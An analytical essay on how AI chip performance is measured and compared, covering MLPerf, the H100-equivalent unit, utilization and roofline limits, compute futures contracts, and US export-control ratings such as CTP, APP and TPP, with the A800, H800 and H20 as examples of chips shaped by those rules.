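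In June, MLCommons announced record participation by 24 organisations and described this as evidence of a broad ecosystem, though most of the 24 build or rent out computers that contain other companies' chips. The list includes NVIDIA, AMD and Google, but not Amazon, Huawei, Intel or Cerebras, which also design AI chips. Their absence doesn't prove that their chips are slow. A company may stay away because its chip would lose or because preparing an entry takes skilled engineers away from paying customers, and outsiders cannot tell which.

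The other complaint is that companies tune their systems to the tests. They know in advance which models the suite contains, so their engineers can spend months optimizing software for those few models. Koparkar writes that Rubin's performance will keep improving through software optimization, so part of any MLPerf score reflects the quality of the software as well as the hardware.

MLCommons accepts this and regards it as part of the benchmark's purpose. To encourage better software as well as better hardware, it lets submitters rewrite the reference programs. It says its accuracy requirement highlights the performance differences that such design choices produce. That is a fair answer for a company training a similar model, especially since submitters must publish their code and customers can reuse it. A researcher with an unusual model gets the same chip without the months of tuning, and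 should expect it to run more slowly than the MLPerf result suggests.

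## Converting different AI chips into one unit

A benchmark result describes one system on one task, and many chips have no result at all. Benchmarks are therefore little help to forecasters estimating how much AI computing power the world has, or how much of it is in China. Forecasters have to add up millions of chips from rival companies, so they first convert each one into some number of a familiar chip, and the total depends on the conversion rates they use.

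### The H100-equivalent

The usual reference chip is NVIDIA's H100, which AI companies used more than any other in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines the unit like this:

$$\text{H100-equivalents} = \text{number of chips} \times \frac{\text{chip's peak dense 8-bit rate}}{\text{H100's peak dense 8-bit rate}}.$$

The H100's rate is about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Integer and floating-point operations both qualify, but skipped multiplications by zero do not. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose 8-bit numbers because it understands that the major labs now use them widely, both to train models and to run them. When the group launched the database, it put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents,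 according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Other analysts have copied the method, including ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy, but argues that the choice of 8 bits rarely matters, because a chip's peak usually doubles when the bit width halves. That was a good argument until this year. The two newest chips break the pattern, as dividing their makers' listed figures by the H100's shows:

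| Chip | 8-bit rate (H100 = 1) | 16-bit rate (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| NVIDIA GB300 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 8.8 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| AMD MI455X | 10.2 | 5.1 | 7.0 |

A company that trains in 16-bit numbers and replaces its H100s with Rubins would get less than half the increase in computing power calculated from H100-equivalents.

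The adder chip does 4 × 10¹⁶ integer additions per second. The formula doesn't require chips to multiply, so each adder chip would count as 20 H100s. Epoch AI avoids this problem by limiting the database to dedicated AI chips from NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Knight did much the same in 1966 when he left special-purpose computers off his list. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a set of predictions about AI, instead includes only chips that have a Total Processing Performance of at least 4,000 and meet a second minimum for performance relative to chip area.

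### A unit for trading computing time

People who buy and sell computing time also want a common unit. In May 2026 the futures exchange CME Group and the data company Silicon Data announced contracts that would let a company lock in a price for renting AI chips. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the contracts use a Standardized Compute Unit, defined as one H100 running 16-bit arithmetic for one hour, and convert other chips to it with preset coefficients. If the coefficients followed peak rates, an hour on a Rubin would be worth 4.0 units, although the same chip counts as 8.8 H100-equivalents.

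The Chinese company DataCanvas already bills customers in a different unit, 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second for one hour. That is the listed rate of NVIDIA's older A100, and an H100-hour equals about 3.2 of these units. The name is also ambiguous, because Li and colleagues found at least five public definitions of a "standard" or "standardized" compute unit.

The final CME contracts largely avoid the conversion. One follows the rental price of the H100 and another follows that of the newer B200. Each covers 730 hours on a single GPU, or about a month. Buyer and seller settle the difference in cash instead of exchanging computing time. As of October, regulators had not yet approved the contracts, and a rival exchange, Nodal, had announced its own.

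Rental prices handle the adder chip better than any formula, because nobody would rent one. But prices also respond to shortages. If the rent for an H100 doubled next month, the chip would not calculate any faster. A price index can therefore protect a company's budget, but it doesn't measure how much computing anyone can do.

### Utilization in training

Epoch AI's conversion compares peak rates, while a user gets the sustained rate. For any chip A, the two are related by

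$$\frac{\text{sustained rate of A}}{\text{sustained rate of H100}} = \frac{\text{peak of A}}{\text{peak of H100}} \times \frac{\text{utilization of A}}{\text{utilization of H100}}.$$

The H100-equivalent leaves out the last fraction, so it is correct only if both chips have the same utilization.

For training, engineers usually report model FLOP utilization, which is the number of operations the model's mathematics requires divided by the number the chips could have done at peak in the same time. Repeated calculations don't count, just as dummy loops don't count in Linpack. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for training the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024. It used H100s, which have a 16-bit peak of about 990 trillion operations per second, so each chip sustained roughly 375 to 425 trillion.

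*The case for fine grained tracking of compute for AI* (2026), by the chip engineer Farhan Shafiq and the governance researcher Katherine Biewer, collects more recent figures. The cloud company CoreWeave reports more than 50 percent on NVIDIA's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and puts public benchmarks at 35 to 45 percent. Shafiq and Biewer give 35 to 50 percent as typical for well-optimised work and as little as 10 to 20 percent for less optimised work.

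Differences in utilization change the exchange rate by a factor of about 1.4 at most between two well-tuned training runs, which is tolerable in a global estimate. Between a well-tuned system and a badly tuned one, the factor can reach five. This matters most for Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for these chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. Counting Chinese chips at their peak rate probably overstates their contribution.

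Adding up the speeds of individual chips also overstates their combined speed. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series on computing and AI forecasts, points out that ten GPUs that each do 10 TFLOP/s don't make a 100 TFLOP/s machine, because they have to wait for one another's results.

### The roofline model

Training reuses each number many times, which keeps utilization fairly high. Running a finished model often doesn't. Engineers predict the result with the roofline model, which turns the earlier rule about memory and arithmetic into a speed limit:

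$$\text{attainable rate} = \min\left(\text{peak rate},\ \text{memory bandwidth} \times \text{operations per byte}\right).$$

On a graph of speed against operations per byte, a chip's maximum speed rises in a straight line while memory is the bottleneck, then goes flat once arithmetic is. The H100's memory moves 3.35 trillion bytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, so with 8-bit numbers the line goes flat at about 590 operations per byte.

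*Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* works through a model with 1.6 trillion 8-bit weights on 20 H100s. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token for one user, the chips multiply and add once for each weight, which makes 3.2 trillion operations. They also have to read every weight, or 1.6 trillion bytes. With the H100's listed rates, the two times are

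$$\frac{3.2 \times 10^{12}}{20 \times 1.98 \times 10^{15}} \approx 0.08\ \text{ms}, \qquad \frac{1.6 \times 10^{12}}{20 \times 3.35 \times 10^{12}} \approx 24\ \text{ms}.$$

The arithmetic units work for 0.08 milliseconds out of every 24, a utilization of about 0.3 percent. (The original post uses rounder figures and gets 0.2 percent.) Chips with a hundred times the arithmetic capacity would not give this user an answer any sooner.

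The remedy is again to reuse each weight, this time by serving many users at once. With 8-bit weights, each user adds two operations per byte, so it takes about 295 simultaneous users to reach the point where arithmetic, rather than memory bandwidth, limits speed. But the chips must also store and read a separate record of each user's conversation. In this example, the weights fill all 1.6 trillion bytes of memory on the 20 H100s (80 GB each), leaving no room for even one record. Memory capacity therefore matters along with bandwidth. *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) models inference speed using arithmetic, bandwidth, capacity and the delay when chips synchronise, while the H100-equivalent includes only arithmetic.

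NVIDIA's H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory but no extra arithmetic, so it counts as exactly one H100-equivalent. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article by the investment firm Wing, reports that the H200 produces up to 1.9 times as much text as the H100 when running a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The faster memory accounts for a factor of 1.43. The rest presumably comes from capacity, since the H200's 141 GB can hold more conversations at once.

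Memory capacity can greatly affect how many users a server can handle. If a model's weights fill 600 GB, a server with eight H100s has 40 GB left for conversations, and one with eight H200s has 528 GB. The second server has about thirteen times as much room, though both count as eight H100-equivalents.

### An exchange rate for AI agents

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced a second unit to deal with this. Jason Li's *Inference Performance Index* (2026) compares chips by how much work they could do running finished models, accounting for memory and the links between chips, with NVIDIA's GB300 as the reference chip. For AI agents, which work through long tasks and keep long records, the index rates a GB300 at about 25 H100s, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). A comparison based only on 8-bit arithmetic would rate a GB300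 at 2.5 H100s.

The GB300 has only about two and a half times the arithmetic throughput and memory bandwidth, which is too little to explain a factor of 25. A large part of the difference comes from the links between chips. NVIDIA sells the same generation of chip in groups of 72 and in groups of eight, and the index gives each chip in the larger group about 1.9 times the capacity of a chip in the smaller one. A large group needs fewer copies of the weights, which leaves more memory for conversations.

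The index comes from a model of the hardware, so it needs to be checked against real machines. A benchmark of AI agents in Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives it some support. Each GB300 in a 72-chip system kept 57.5 agents running, compared with 1.4 for each H200, a ratio of 41. The tasks and software differ from Epoch AI's, so the two ratios needn't match, but both are far from 2.5.

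No single conversion ratio between chips can be right for every service, because an operator can trade speed for each user against total output. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, calculates the best available trade-offs between cost per token and the speed at which one user receives tokens. In a recent MLPerf result that Nexithon Technologies cites, a Rubin system served 1,536 requests at once and produced 48,929 tokens per second, or 32 for each request. With five requests, each got 161 tokens per second, but the total fell to 804. The ranking of two chips could easily reverse between those two settings.

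The equipment around the chips also affects their useful output. The storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius ran a model on eight GPUs for eight hours, with and without shared flash storage for past conversations. With the storage, the GPUs produced 3.7 times as many tokens per hour. Without it, 60 percent of the work of reading prompts repeated earlier calculations. WEKA sells such storage and had a strong incentive to choose a task that suited it. Still, simply counting sustained operations would have given the repeated calculations the same weight as new ones. Software can have a similar effect. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that NVIDIA doubled its throughput on unchanged hardware.

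### Ten mixed servers in Shanghai

Another approach is to measure each chip and correct its rating. Li and colleagues at KunlunMeta Research in Shanghai describe a site with ten servers of eight chips each. Two servers contain NVIDIA's H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market, and two contain AMD's MI300X and MI308X. The other six contain Chinese chips, Huawei's Ascend 910B and Muxi's C500. The company rates each chip on five properties and combines the ratings into a weighted score, with the H100 set at 1. It then adjusts the score for heat, faults, competing jobs and slow links between chips.

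The paper gives one set of ratings calculated from data sheets and another calibrated on measurements. The two sets differ by 74.2 percent for the MI300X and, in the opposite direction, by 31.1 percent for the Ascend 910B and 30.9 percent for the C500. The exchange rate between an MI300X and an Ascend 910B therefore changes by a factor of 2.5 depending on which set a customer uses.

Li and colleagues present this as direct evidence that data sheets can't measure the computing a customer receives. They gain if readers agree, because they are promoting their own metering system, which does the calibration. The disagreement also doesn't establish which set of ratings is right. They acknowledge that nobody can reproduce the calibrated ratings from public data sheets. The H200, for which they report a 10.5 percent difference, was not among the ten servers. An outsider could settle this by timing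 the same model on each type of chip. Their general point is still sound, because the roofline model also predicts that data sheets will mislead, though it can't confirm the 74 percent figure.

The five weights also bring back a problem with Knight's formula, where the choice of weights could reverse a ranking.

### Chips without external memory

These conversions work best for chips that resemble an H100. GPUs keep a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Groq, a company whose technology NVIDIA licensed for $20 billion, puts the memory on the processor itself. Shafiq and Biewer report that Groq's chip moves 150 trillion bytes per second, about 19 times as much as a B200's external memory. A forecaster who measured computing power by shipments of high-bandwidth memory would count Groq's chip as zero.

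A Groq chip's H100-equivalent wouldn't be much better. On-chip memory takes up so much space that an operator has to spread a large model over many chips. The peak rate would understate how quickly such a system can answer one user, and it wouldn't measure how many chips it takes to hold the model.

The company Taalas goes further and wires a particular model into the chip. The weights are part of the circuit, so the chip never has to fetch them, and the slope of the roofline, at least for weights, disappears. Suppose such a chip contained a model with 8 billion weights and produced 10,000 tokens per second for one user. That takes

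$$10{,}000 \times 2 \times 8 \times 10^{9} = 1.6 \times 10^{14}\ \text{operations per second},$$

or 0.08 H100-equivalents. Yet an H100 could read 8 billion bytes of weights only 419 times a second, so it would give that user at most 419 tokens per second, and the wired chip would be 24 times as fast. If the H100 served hundreds of users together, it could produce more text in total than the wired chip. For training, or for any other model, the wired chip is as useless as a Bitcoin mining chip.

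### A separate model for each architecture

Shafiq and Biewer conclude that forecasters should stop reducing all hardware to one measure and instead keep a profile of each type of chip, recording what currently limits it in design, manufacture and use. GPUs are limited most in use, by low utilization. Cerebras's dinner-plate-sized processors are limited by how many its manufacturer can produce, and Groq's chips by the density and cost of on-chip memory. Forecasters would then estimate what would happen to each type if its main limit were removed.

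Their weakest argument is that a FLOP on a FuriosaAI chip performs more computation than a FLOP on a GPU, because the chip works on larger blocks of data at once. A multiplication gives the same result on either chip. The larger blocks let the FuriosaAI chip do more operations for each byte it fetches, which improves utilization, and the roofline model already accounts for that.

Shafiq and Biewer's main argument is stronger, since the Groq and Taalas examples show that one conversion rate can be wrong by a large factor in either direction. But without a common unit, nobody could add the profiles together. Officials could not say how much computing power a country has, and a forecaster could not tell whether a million new Groq chips would make up for a shortage of GPUs. Shafiq and Biewer have so far described their framework but not published the models. They also expect GPUs to dominate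 until 2028, so they accept that the old method may not cause large errors before then.

Predictions from separate models could still be added up if they were all for the same output. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* does this for a simple case. It estimates the total output if every GB200 and GB300 in the world, 3.4 million GPUs at the end of 2025, ran the open model Kimi K2.6. Those two chips are closely related and make up only about 40 percent of the world's supply in FLOP/s. Including the other 60 percent would require something like Shafiq and Biewer's profiles, and the total would still apply only to the chosen AI model.

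### How the unit changes the trend

Errors in the conversion rate change over time because different properties of computers improve at different speeds. This distorts estimates of growth, which a constant error would not affect. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reports two estimates made in 2008 by the researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Measured in MIPS, the computing power a dollar buys grew tenfold every 5.6 years. Measured in FLOP/s on Linpack, it grew tenfold every 7.7 years. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 5.3 to 5.9 years and 6.5 to 9.2 years, don't overlap. Over 50 years, the first rate gives growth by a factor of about 850 million and the second by about 3 million.

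Sandberg and Bostrom also found that FLOP/s grows slightly more slowly than MIPS, in proportion to MIPS to the power 0.89. If computer prices stayed constant, that would lengthen the 5.6 years to 6.3, about a third of the way to 7.7. The rest of the gap may arise because the two series cover different machines and years.

The same thing happens with modern GPUs. Del Sozzo and colleagues, who studied NVIDIA's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025, give these doubling times:

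| What doubles | Doubling time (years) | Growth in ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 1.43 | 127-fold |
| 32-bit operations per second | 1.67 | 63-fold |
| 64-bit operations per second | 2.05 to 3.79 | 6- to 29-fold |
| Memory size and bandwidth | 3.29 to 3.41 | about 8-fold |
| Release price | 5.03 | 4-fold |
| Power consumption | 15 | 1.6-fold |

Dividing by price makes the contrast sharper. At these rates, the 16-bit arithmetic a dollar buys doubles about every two years, while the memory bandwidth it buys doubles about every ten. The two-year figure seems reliable, because Epoch AI gets nearly the same result from sales data. It measures computing power as operations multiplied by bit width, and finds that chips bought at the end of 2025 gave about 2.5 times as much per dollar as those bought in early 2023. The two-year figure is unsuitable for forecasting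 the cost of work limited mainly by memory bandwidth.

Capacity for running AI agents has recently grown faster than FLOP/s suggests. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, Jason Li combined the new index with chip sales and found that this capacity grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If both rates lasted three years, agent capacity would grow 97-fold and 8-bit capacity 18-fold. They may not last, since moving from groups of eight chips to groups of 72 is a large step that manufacturers can't easily repeat every year.

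Two growth estimates in the same unit can differ and both be correct, because they may measure different quantities over different periods. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson gives a doubling time of seven months for the total capacity available since 2022. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give nine months for the capacity added each quarter since 2024.

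Comparisons between countries also depend on the unit. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, uses Ascend 910B and 910C chips and has a capacity of about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that this is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. This implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

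Li and colleagues found an error of 31 percent in the rating of the Ascend 910B. An error of that size in the rating of Horinger's Ascend chips would change its share from 7 percent to 5 or 10 percent, which is still far behind Colossus 2. The gap could be much wider for running agents. If the chips in Colossus 2 had the GB300's tenfold advantage over their H100-equivalents and Huawei's chips had none, Horinger's share would be 0.7 percent.

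The choice of unit matters more for forecasts. Epoch AI expects NVIDIA's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from a factor of 73 in 2026 to 11 in 2028. Over the same period, it expects NVIDIA's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of that memory to grow from a factor of nearly 3 to 9. Multiplying the two puts NVIDIA's lead in total computing power at a factor of a little over 200 in 2026 and about 100 in 2028. The gap would therefore shrink by a factor of nearly seven in memory but only about two in computing power.

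## How export controls rate chips, and how chips were redesigned to fit

A company advertising a chip wants to claim the highest speed it can defend. But if chips rated above a certain limit need an export licence, the company wants to make the most useful chip it can with a rating just below that limit. Export officials should therefore worry about useful chips with low ratings, and have little to fear from the adder chip, which can get a high rating but has no buyers.

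### Composite Theoretical Performance

Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP) rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. US officials had used it for more than a decade when they replaced it in 2006, according to the notice in the Federal Register. The calculation had three steps. The exporter first turned the time for an operation, in microseconds, into a rate for each arithmetic unit:

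$$R_{\text{integer}} = \frac{1}{3\,t_{\text{add}}}, \qquad R_{\text{floating}} = \max\left(\frac{1}{t_{\text{add}}},\ \frac{1}{t_{\text{multiply}}}\right).$$

An integer addition thus earned a third of the credit of a floating-point one. The second step adjusted the rate for the word length $WL$ in bits:

$$TP = R \times \left(\frac{1}{3} + \frac{WL}{96}\right).$$

The bracket is 1 for 64-bit numbers, 0.67 for 32-bit numbers and 0.42 for 8-bit numbers. Finally, the exporter added up the units, starting with the fastest:

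$$CTP = TP_1 + C_2\,TP_2 + \dots + C_n\,TP_n.$$

If the units shared a memory, each coefficient $C$ was usually 0.75. Two processors that each did a billion 64-bit floating-point additions per second would rate 1,000 + 750 = 1,750 MTOPS. If the units did not share a memory, the coefficients depended on the number of units and the speed of the links between them.

The adjustment for word length gave short numbers too much weight. If a designer changes a 64-bit adder so that it can also work as eight separate 8-bit adders, the circuit hardly grows, but its rating rises by a factor of 8 × 0.42 = 3.3. Makers of cheap processors added instructions that work this way to handle pictures and sound, so the ratings overstated how fast their chips were at scientific work.

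The CTP rules don't settle how to rate the adder chip, and two possible readings differ by a factor of more than four million. Each of the chip's 40 million 32-bit adders takes a nanosecond per addition, so each rates 222 MTOPS. If the exporter treats the whole chip as one unit that does 40 million identical additions per cycle, the chip rates 8.9 billion MTOPS. If the exporter treats each adder as a separate unit with no shared memory and no links, only the first twelve add to the rating, and the chip rates about 2,060 MTOPS.

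### Clusters above the limit

Officials had to keep raising the limits as ordinary computers got faster. The Bureau of Export Administration (1994) raised its threshold for a "supercomputer" from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. From January 1996, civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia could get machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. In August 2000 the limit for these countries rose to 28,000 MTOPS.

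The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the system in 2000. Its December report, *Export Controls* (2000), called the system ineffective because anyone could link uncontrolled computers into a cluster. People had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. A buyer in China would have needed a licence for a single machine of 30,000 MTOPS, but not for the parts of a cluster with more than twice that rating.

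Los Alamos, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, told the auditors that running a cluster was harder than building one. Without a vendor's software, the operators had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. So 70,000 MTOPS in a cluster was probably less useful than 70,000 in a finished supercomputer. But Los Alamos also said that people in China and India had the necessary expertise, so the auditors' main point still holds.

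Government experts and industry representatives agreed that MTOPS was an "outdated and invalid" way to decide which computers needed a licence, a problem that raising the limit again would not have fixed. The rating depended mostly on the clock rate and left out memory delays and the connections between processors. Specialists at a 1997 meeting had found that the performance of real systems varied from their ratings by a factor of two.

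The limit also depended little on what a foreign military could do with the machine. Officials expected computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available by early 2001, so they set the limit slightly higher, at 28,000. GAO counted 172 military applications that ran on computers up to that level, including 47 on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS. The president's report to Congress mentioned 22 applications.

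An advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which handles these licences, considered basing the limit on the number of processors instead. Officials would not have had to change such a limit each time processors got faster. But the committee pointed out that the industry had no agreed definition of a processor, and that a count was no more accurate than MTOPS. CTP therefore stayed in use, and its limit rose from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in December 2003, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

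### Adjusted Peak Performance

The committee's experts agreed on a simpler formula in 2004, as GAO later recorded. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate their controls on military and dual-use exports, adopted it in December 2005, and the US put it into effect the following April. Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) is

$$APP = \sum_i W_i R_i,$$

where $R_i$ is the peak rate at which processor $i$ does floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits, in trillions per second. The weight $W_i$ is 0.9 for vector processors, whose instructions work on whole lists of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The result is in weighted teraflops, or WT.

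Officials chose the weights after comparing how vector supercomputers and machines with ordinary processors performed on Linpack and on real applications. The vector machines usually sustained a larger share of their peak speed, and they mattered more for national security. The new limit of 0.75 WT allowed 2.5 teraFLOP/s on ordinary processors but only 0.83 on vector processors.

APP leaves out operations on short numbers, which removed the main source of inflation in CTP. It also rates the adder chip at zero, as it does any processor that cannot do 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. Clusters remained a problem because, under the technical note in the Federal Register, exporters must not calculate an APP for processors joined by a local network, so most home-made clusters had no rating. Officials accepted this, knowing that several Chinese clusters were already on the TOP500 list, and concentrated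 on the specialised machines that foreign buyers could not assemble themselves.

Congress had required the president to explain any change of this kind. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the explanation again did not cover everything the law required, including the effect on national security.

AI made APP obsolete for chips, because neural networks don't need 64-bit numbers. AMD's MI455X does only about 5 trillion 64-bit operations per second, which gives it an APP of 1.5 WT. By 2023 the limit was rising to 70 WT, and a computer with 46 of these chips would still be below it. An AI chip with no 64-bit circuits would have an APP of zero, the same as the adder chip.

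### Total Processing Performance

In October 2022 the US introduced a separate control on AI chips. Most applications to export them to China would face a presumption of denial, according to the Federal Register. The new rating applies to a single chip rather than a whole computer, as APP does, so a buyer who wants to build a cluster needs a licence for its chips. This closes much of the gap that GAO had found.

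The 2022 rule multiplied a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit width, with a limit of 4,800. It did not define an operation. One commenter complained that the industry had no consistent definition either. Another asked whether the rule's mention of "bit-manipulation operations" could cover any kind of data processing, including the work of a network router. Officials conceded that the calculation was ambiguous, and in October 2023 they replaced it with Total Processing Performance, defined in the Federal Register as

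$$TPP = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}.$$

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. The 2 reflects the usual convention of counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations. The bit length is the width of the wider number being multiplied, so a chip that multiplies 4-bit weights by 16-bit inputs counts as a 16-bit chip.

NVIDIA's H100 does 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates per second in 16-bit numbers and twice as many in 8-bit numbers:

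$$2 \times 494.75 \times 16 = 15{,}832, \qquad 2 \times 989.5 \times 8 = 15{,}832.$$

The H100's results agree because its rate doubles when the bit width halves. Like the information-based measure of Hawkins and Vuduc, TPP doesn't rise when wide operations are merely split into narrow ones. If the results differ, the highest one counts. The MI455X scores about 80,000 with 16-bit numbers but 161,000 with 8-bit numbers, so its official TPP would be 161,000.

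The rule counts only dense rates, which exclude the skipped multiplications that NVIDIA includes in its sparse figures. If those were included, the H100 would rate 31,664. The rule also defines the peak as the highest rate that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, so a company that exaggerates its dense speed could push its own chip over the limit.

### The adder chip, and chips that are not quite digital

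The adder chip cannot multiply, so its MacTOPS and TPP are both zero. The 2023 definition thus fixed a problem with the 2022 wording, which on a broad reading would have given the chip a rating of 1.28 million, 267 times the limit, for its 40,000 trillion 32-bit additions per second.

A small change to the circuit brings the problem back. If each unit multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds the product to a 32-bit total, it needs roughly 3,400 transistors, so about 24 million units fit on a chip of the H100's size. At 1 GHz they do 23,700 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, which gives a TPP of about 379,000, or 24 times the H100's. Yet the chip cannot run a program and has far too little memory bandwidth. TPP is therefore hardly better than a plain operation count as a measure of computing power. It still does little harm as an export rule, because it would only require an unnecessary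 licence for a chip that nobody would buy.

Unusual chips that people do want are harder to classify. The rule applies to chips with "one or more digital processing units", and its examples include in-memory processors and application-specific circuits. Many in-memory processors multiply with analog electrical currents, but they normally also contain digital circuits that convert and direct the signals, so an exporter could not safely assume that the rule excludes them. Calculating their TPP is difficult because it depends on bit length, which a current or a beam of light doesn't have. Officials could reasonably use the bit length of the digital numbers before conversion, though the definition of TPP doesn't mention conversion.

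A chip with one AI model wired into it can be fast and still have a low rating. The one in the earlier example does 160 trillion operations per second on 8-bit weights, which corresponds to a TPP of 1,280. That is below every limit in the 2023 rule, although the chip could answer one user 24 times as fast as an H100. (Its official rating would be higher if its peak were well above the rate it sustains.) The designer could also argue that the chip has no multipliers, because a circuit can multiply by a fixed weight using only shifts and additions. To multiply a number by 5, for instance, it adds the number to four times itself. Officials could reply that this is still a multiply-accumulate, whichever circuit does it. Exports of this chip would matter less to them than its speed suggests, because the buyer could not use it to train anything or to run another model.

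### The A800 and H800

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it had a rating of at least 4,800 and could also exchange at least 600 billion bytes per second (600 GB/s) with other chips. Officials wanted to restrict large training runs, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange results. NVIDIA's A100 met both conditions, with a rating of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 GB/s.

The controls applied only to chips that exceeded both limits, so NVIDIA only had to bring a chip under one of them. It released the A800, an A100 with links reduced to 400 GB/s, and later the H800, an H100 with links reduced from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s. Both kept the full 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic speed of the original chips.

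| NVIDIA chip | TPP | Links to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 |

Slower links make chips wait longer for data from one another, but engineers can rearrange a training run so that less data crosses the links. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. In the 2023 rule, officials wrote that certain chips below the old limits "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". They removed the link condition from the main control, so the A800 and the H800 both needed a licence because of their TPP alone.

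### Performance density

If TPP were the only limit, a manufacturer could divide a controlled chip into several smaller ones. The 2023 rule therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The area includes only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is

$$\frac{15{,}832}{814} \approx 19.4.$$

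A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of 3,958, safely under 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4. The rule has two levels of control:

| Level | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 4,800 or more | any |
| Stricter | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lighter | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lighter | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

At the lighter level, an exporter could ship a data-centre chip to China after notifying the government and waiting 25 days for any objection. The quarter-sized H100 falls under the stricter level because of its density. A tenth of an H100 would escape the controls completely, since its TPP would be 1,583. Buyers could therefore still work around the density limit by connecting ten such chips to match the original's total arithmetic, but the connections would use power and slow the work down.

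Whether a chip is controlled also depends partly on how the company markets it. Below a TPP of 4,800, the control applies only to chips "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". A small, dense chip with a TPP of 4,000 would need a licence as a data-centre product but not as a gaming product. Officials made this distinction because they reasonably wanted to avoid controlling more and more consumer electronics as chips improved.

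The rules for whole machines use a similar idea. KPMG (2022) quotes the 2022 rule's definition of a supercomputer as at least 100 petaFLOP/s with 64-bit numbers, or 200 with 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. Without the volume limit, the definition could cover any large collection of computers, however far apart. The number format makes a large difference, because it would take 20,000 MI455Xs to reach the 64-bit threshold but only 635 to reach the 32-bit one.

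### The H20

NVIDIA designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fit the new limits. It does 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the first of the lighter controls begins. Its density also had to stay below 3.2. A chip with a TPP of almost 2,400 can manage that only if its area is at least

$$\frac{2{,}400}{3.2} = 750\ \text{square millimetres}.$$

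The density measure was intended to stop companies from selling many small chips, but it also encouraged NVIDIA to sell a large one with much of its arithmetic circuitry disabled. The H20's die is the same size as the H100's, and the disabled circuits still count as area, so its density is only 2.9.

The H20 can do less than a sixth as much arithmetic per second as the H100, but it has 19 percent more memory bandwidth. It is much worse for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit, but it can be better for running a finished model. An H100 can read all the weights of the 8-billion-weight model from the earlier example 419 times a second, and an H20 can read them 500 times, so a single user would get text faster from the H20.

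The H20's advantage disappears as more people use the model at once. With 8-bit weights, an H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users, compared with about 295 for an H100. A company serving hundreds of people per chip would still prefer the H100. Long conversations restore some of the H20's advantage, because both chips then spend more of their time reading memory.

### Bandwidth enters the rules

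In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or combination of the two. This was the first time officials had restricted an AI chip for how fast it moved data even though its arithmetic speed was within the limits. By August they were granting licences for the H20.

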